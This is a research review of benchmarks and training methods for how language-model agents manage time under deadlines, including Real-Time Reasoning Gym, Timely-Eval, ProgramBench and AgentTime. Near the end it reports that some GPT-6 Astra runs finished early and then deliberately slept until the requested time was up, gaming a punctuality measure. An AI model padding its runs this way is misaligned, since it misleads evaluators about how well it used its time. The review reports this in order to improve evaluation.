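Wen and colleagues test how well an agent manages its own time in Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which measures time in tokens so that the speed of the model service doesn't affect the result. The game advances after every 32,000 tokens at the lowest time pressure, and after every 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 at higher pressures. In Freeway, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, food disappears after a fixed number of steps. In Overcooked, the agent makes soup with a scripted partner who chooses at random where to put the onions.

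The researchers compared three kinds of agent. The *reactive agent* uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, and picks a new action at every step of the game. The *planning agent* uses DeepSeek-R1, which reasons for as many steps as necessary and then carries out a sequence of actions. *AgileThinker* runs both models in parallel. R1 plans from a snapshot of the game without interruption. Near the end of each step, V3 reads the latest state and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses the action.

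| Average score over three games | 32,000 tokens per step | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Planning agent | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| AgileThinker | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The values in the reactive agent's row stay about the same because it can answer within even the shortest step. The planning agent fails because its plans are out of date by the time they arrive.

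The results differed between games in ways the averages don't show. In Snake, the planning agent's score had already dropped from 0.96 to 0.40 at 16,000 tokens, while in Overcooked it was perfect at 16,000 and fell to 0.09 at 8,000. At the highest pressure in Snake, the reactive agent scored 0.48 and AgileThinker 0.42, so running a planner alongside a reactive agent doesn't always help.

AgileThinker allocates time better, but its designers set the allocation by fixing the share of each step that V3 gets. The best share depends on the game. With 8,000 tokens per step, it was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games. AgileThinker also runs two models at once, which the token clock doesn't count as extra time. When the two models had to share a limited rate of generation, the average score at 8,000 tokens fell only from 0.77 to 0.72, so extra computation explains little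 of the advantage.

### What remains when the harness cuts off reasoning

Stopping a slow planner's reasoning at the end of each step failed almost completely as a remedy for R1, which scored 0.01 under a token cap, because a reasoning model normally writes its answer last. If it needs 4,100 tokens and the harness stops it at 4,000, it may have compared every legal move in detail without writing down a choice.

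Giving the model a budget in advance doesn't reliably solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, has a setting for the number of thinking tokens, but it often exceeded that number. When the budget was set to the length of a step, it scored 0.93 in Freeway with steps of 32,000 tokens, 0.09 with 8,000 and zero with 4,000. With thinking switched off, it scored 0.12 at every step length, so it did better without thinking at the two shortest.

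*Engagement Process* (2026) measures whether a model answers correctly separately from whether it does so in time. It compares two versions of Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics problems with no reward for speed. During training, one could write up to about 8,000 tokens per answer and the other up to about 16,000. In the test, both had a budget of 1,000 tokens and were told to answer immediately because time was urgent. Their overall accuracy was almost identical, at 78.6 and 78.2 percent, but the first version solved 28.4 percent of problems within the budget and the second only 3.7 percent. Since the two have the same size and practically the same ability, the gap must come from habits they acquired in training.

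### Training with the clock running

In November 2026, Schneider and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to manage its time better. They trained several agents from the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to play Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger. One agent trained with the clock paused while it thought, and another with a live clock that counted tokens. The researchers then shortened the step from 400 tokens to 50, enough for a sentence or two.

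The agent trained with a paused clock lost at least 97 percent of its reward on every task. The agent trained with a live clock lost 18 percent on familiar tasks and 31 percent on tasks it had not practised, such as eating numbered pieces of food in order. Both agents had the same number of parameters, and each token counted as the same amount of clock time for both, so a faster server can't explain the difference.

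The method changes the training in three ways. The agent practises in a game that keeps moving, so its reward reflects what a delay costs. The harness also adds each new state of the game to the model's context while it is still reasoning, so the model can drop a plan that no longer fits. Finally, the game starts slowly and speeds up on a schedule. At training step $n$, the number of tokens per game step is

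$$\Delta_n = 1600\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{end}}}{1600}\right)^{\lfloor n/40\rfloor/16}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{end}}$ is the target. For a target of 50 tokens, this shortens the game step by about a fifth after every 40 of the 640 training steps.

To find out how much each change contributes, Schneider and colleagues added them one at a time in Snake.

| Reward (maximum 1) | Familiar tasks: 200 tokens | 100 | 50 | New task: 200 tokens | 100 | 50 |
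|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused clock in training | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + practice with a live clock | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + new states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradual speed-up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The rise between the first two rows is the clearest evidence of learned behaviour, because the harness is the same in both. Practice with a live clock alone raised the reward at 50 tokens from 0.02 to 0.55 on familiar tasks and from 0.01 to 0.52 on the new one. Adding new states during reasoning changes the harness as well as the training. It helped a great deal at 200 tokens but little at 50, perhaps because such a short step leaves hardly any reasoning to revise. The gradual speed-up mattered most on familiar tasks at high pressure. (The size of each contribution may depend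 on the order in which the researchers added the changes.)

The researchers also sorted lost games by whether the agent's own action caused the loss or the environment changed while it was still thinking. The following results are for the new Frogger task at 50 tokens per step and include an agent that had to answer within every step in both training and testing.

| Percentage of games | Won | Lost by acting | Lost by waiting |
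|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a paused clock | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Forced to answer within each step | 24 | 76 | 0 |
| Trained with a live clock, all three changes | 69 | 12 | 19 |

Forcing an answer made the agent act at every step, but the actions were bad. The same agent had won 97 percent of its games with 400 tokens per step, so forcing an answer works when the step is long enough to find a good move. The agent trained with a live clock could let a step pass when it needed to think, and it won far more often under high time pressure. An agent that never reasoned did worse on average than the two trained under time pressure, so some reasoning was worth the time even in very short steps.

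The categories overlap somewhat. If an agent steps into a busy lane and a car hits it two moves later while it is thinking, the loss counts as waiting, even though the step may have been the mistake.

### Faster, better allocated or better informed

An agent's timed score can also rise because the model runs faster or the agent knows more about the task. Developers should distinguish these causes when deciding what to improve next.

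The adjustable-precision method in *Win Fast or Lose Slow* makes a model faster but somewhat lowers its quality. Kang and colleagues store most of the model's layers in 8 bits and convert a chosen share to 4 bits, starting with the layers whose output changes least. Converting a larger share makes the model answer sooner. In the trading simulation, a model with 14 billion parameters took 801 milliseconds per decision with all layers in 8 bits and earned 23.1 percent in a day. With a fifth of the layers in 4 bits, it took 713 milliseconds and earned 26.5 percent. It earned 12.9 percent with two fifths in 4 bits and made no profit with three fifths.

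In Street Fighter, the best setting for a 3-billion-parameter model had 30 percent of the layers in 4 bits. It won 80 percent of its matches against the same model in 16 bits, compared with 72.5 percent when every layer used 8 bits. The exact optimum is uncertain, because that difference is only three wins out of 40 matches and the trading result comes from two stocks on a single day. The collapse at high compression is much clearer. Responding faster than about 200 milliseconds doesn't help, because the game can't process actions any faster. The model doesn't decide for itself when to think longer at any of these settings.

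Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, vary the delay of the tools instead. Their benchmark, Timely-Eval, includes text adventures such as Zork, in which each command takes effect immediately or after a delay of about 2, 10 or 50 seconds. If $T$ is the time allowed, the number of commands an agent can issue is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{T}{t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{tool}}}$$

Suppose a small model takes 2 seconds per command, a large one takes 6, and both have ten minutes. With no tool delay, the small model can issue 300 commands and the large one 100. With a 50-second delay per command, they can issue 11 and 10, so the large model's better choices matter more than its slowness. The results followed this pattern. In the game Detective with no delay, Qwen3-8B beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions at time budgets of 50 to 120 seconds. With the longest delay, the 32-billion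 version did best in all four games. The smallest models lost at every delay because they played too badly. This comparison measures the models' relative speed and ability rather than how well they manage their time, since each winner might still be allocating its time poorly.

Another part of Timely-Eval does test how models allocate their time. Ma and colleagues measured how long a model normally took for each question, then allowed three quarters of that time and gave the model a timer it could call. Qwen3-8B finished only 30 percent of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, in time. The untrained Qwen models changed the length of their reasoning little when the limit changed. Models with a timer also didn't always use it well. DeepSeek-V3.2 checked it on every AIME problem but finished only a third on time, and GPT-5.1 checked it on only 8 percent of the problems in an easier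 mathematics set.

Ma and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to manage its time, first on worked examples from larger models and then with this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{late} \\ r_f & \text{on time but wrong} \\ r_f + r + \lambda \sin\!\left(\dfrac{\pi t}{2T}\right) & \text{on time and right} \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the time the model used, $r_f$ a small reward for finishing properly and $r$ the reward for a correct answer. The worked examples alone raised the share of AIME problems finished on time to 47 percent. Further training for accuracy, without time in the reward, lowered it to 33 percent, while training with the reward above raised it to 53 percent. The percentages fit a set of 30 problems, so the fully trained model finished seven more on time than the original did but solved only two more, apparently because some of the time it saved had been necessary. The sine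 term also gives the model a larger reward for using more of the available time, which might teach it to use time it doesn't need.

TORSI, a method by Pan and colleagues, mainly changes the agent's information about the task. Between games, the slow reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol analyzes the failures of Jev, the fast decision model that overtook it in RealtimeBench once time was limited. GPT-6.1-sol tries other actions from saved positions with the game paused or slowed, and Jev tests the draft advice in live play. GPT-6.1-sol then writes short rules, which Jev keeps only if they improve its score on a separate set of tasks. In Mario, for example, Jev should release the jump button before starting another jump. In Snake, it should keep an escape route open instead of chasing food into a dead end.

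After two rounds of these lessons, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19 out of 100, with the same weights and clock and no calls to the teacher during play. After one round, lessons that both models had tested in practice gave 19.35, while lessons written from the failures alone gave 13.08, slightly below the starting score. A few rules also affect timing. One in Tetris lets Jev ask for a second decision when its chosen placement has become unreachable, which slightly changes how it allocates its time.

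The same rules raised the score of another fast model, StartLux 4B, from 12.22 to 25.05. About four fifths of this gain came from one game, Temple, where its score rose from 2 to 65. StartLux 27B improved by only about four points on average and got worse in two games, so advice that helps one fast model can evidently hinder another.

### A procedure for testing allocation

To test how an agent manages its time, an evaluator needs the same tasks with several limits and a clock that treats every token alike. Limits of a quarter, half, once and twice the agent's normal thinking time cover a useful range. The basic measurement is how much the thinking time $t$ changes with the limit $T$ on the same task:

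$$b = \frac{\ln t_2 - \ln t_1}{\ln T_2 - \ln T_1}$$

A value of 0 means the agent ignores the limit, and 1 means it uses time in proportion. The ideal isn't always 1, since an easy question shouldn't take longer just because there is more time. The number tells most where the limit is shorter than the agent's normal thinking time. Here are two hypothetical agents with the same speed, both of which get 80 percent of tasks right without a limit:

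| Limit in tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: typical length | 3,900 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,100 |
| Agent A: right and on time | 2% | 8% | 40% | 76% |
| Agent B: typical length | 800 | 1,500 | 2,700 | 3,600 |
| Agent B: right and on time | 45% | 58% | 70% | 77% |

Between the shortest and longest limits, $b$ is about 0.02 for A and 0.72 for B. A faster service would help A, but so would learning to stop. To see whether A could have stopped earlier, the evaluator can let it repeat the same decisions without a limit and look for short answers that are correct. If it sometimes reaches the right move in 900 tokens, it doesn't always need 4,000. If its shortest correct answer takes 3,500, it probably does need most of them. (With only a few legal moves, some of the short answers will be lucky guesses.)

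The evaluator should also vary whether the agent receives no information about the time, the total at the start, or the remaining time at every turn. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, compared the last two in simulated job negotiations. Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a version of the model behind ChatGPT, had four to six minutes to agree on a contract. The clock counted the time a person would take to say their messages and left out their reasoning, so a slow service couldn't cause a failure.

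When the agents knew only the total time, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When they could also see the remaining time at every turn, they reached one in 97 of 300. Their offers were worth about the same either way, but the agents accepted each other's offers much more often when they could see the time. When the limit was five messages instead of a length of time, they agreed in 99 percent of cases. The timed negotiations averaged about seven messages, so the agents had enough turns to make a deal. They were evidently able to negotiate one but didn't recognize when to close it.

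Telling models the remaining time closed only part of the gap. Sehgal and colleagues also found that describing the urgency could work better than a countdown, and that telling models to track the time themselves helped some and hurt others. Evaluators should therefore use the same wording when comparing agents, and try at least two wordings before concluding that an agent can't adapt.

Withholding the time is harder when an agent can use a computer, because it can look up the time with a single command. Testers have to block the system clock and remove timestamps from tool outputs, or at least record when the agent checks the time.

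### Warnings and usable answers

Some tests give the agent information about time only when it has nearly run out. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents get an existing program and its documentation, but not its source code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. Each run is limited to six hours and 1,000 steps. When fewer than 10 minutes or 20 steps remain, the harness warns the agent to wrap up and make sure its solution compiles.

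This warning is sensible because it directs the agent towards something the tests can grade. A half-finished improvement that doesn't compile may score zero, even if the version from an hour earlier passed most tests. But a single command may run for up to three minutes, so 10 minutes might be enough for only three slow ones. The warning also means that the test measures how an agent reacts to a reminder, which is easier than keeping track of six hours.

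An evaluator could measure the effect of the warning by running the same tasks with and without it and comparing how many agents stopped by the time limit leave a working program. The limit would have to be shorter than six hours, because only 34 of 1,800 runs lasted that long, 29 of them with Claude Opus 4.6, so the warning could rarely have made a difference. The evaluator could also give the warning 30 or 60 minutes before the end to see how much notice an agent needs.

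Another useful measure is when the agent first had a usable answer. Yang and colleagues reconstructed the agents' files after every turn to see how the programs grew. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built its programs gradually, while GPT-5.4 usually wrote nearly all of its code in one edit. An evaluator could run the tests on each reconstructed version and plot the score over time. An agent that has a working program after one hour and a slightly better one after five would do well with almost any limit, but if its program first works in the last ten minutes, a small delay could leave it without a working program.

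In a game, the equivalent is to ask the agent for a provisional move first and let it replace that move until time runs out. The harness would then always have a move the agent chose, and the evaluator could compare the first and last moves to see whether the extra thinking led to a better one.

### Do the results extend to long tasks?

The training results come from one small model in simple two-dimensional games. Schneider and colleagues note that their gradual speed-up requires control over how fast the environment changes, which a trainer doesn't have in the physical world. In long coding tasks, unlike these games, the environment usually doesn't change while the model thinks, and tools take up much of the time, so the important decisions are often which program to run and when to stop. In Timely-Eval's machine-learning tasks, larger models sometimes wrote code so elaborate that running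 it exceeded the time limit. A model that had learned only to think briefly could make the same mistake.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, provide more direct evidence about long tasks. They asked agents to work on each of 222 tasks for a stated time, from about a minute to 60 hours, and removed the tasks' own time limits. Each agent attempted each task three times with different requested times, so runs of the same task can be compared.

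| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical miss | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18-fold | 12.1-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77-fold | 5.0-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86-fold | 1.9-fold |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. When given the shortest time requested for each task, it overran in 79 percent of runs and typically took 1.8 times as long as asked. Many of those runs would have failed under a firm deadline. It adapted much better to open-ended work, where there was always something left to improve. On one optimization problem, requests for 10, 40 and 150 minutes led to runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes.

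As in the small-game studies, control over time depended strongly on the model. When the researchers ran Fable in OpenAI's Codex harness and Astra in Anthropic's Claude Code on a subset of tasks, most of the gap remained. The results don't show that training on a game with a live clock would improve an eight-hour coding run. A request to work for an hour also differs from a one-hour deadline, because an agent that finishes a simple repair in ten minutes and stops has met the deadline but hasn't followed the request.

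An agent can also keep to the requested time without using it well. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then explicitly slept until the time was up. Such runs would score well if a test measured only punctuality, so a long test should also record what the agent did in each part of the run and whether its work improved.

Some long tasks also require timely responses along the way. A laboratory experiment may take days, but a reaction or cell culture keeps changing while the model works out its answer. *Late but Valuable* (2026) points out that a late answer can waste a sample, reagents and instrument time. An agent for such work would need to pass both a test with a live clock and one with a long task timeout.
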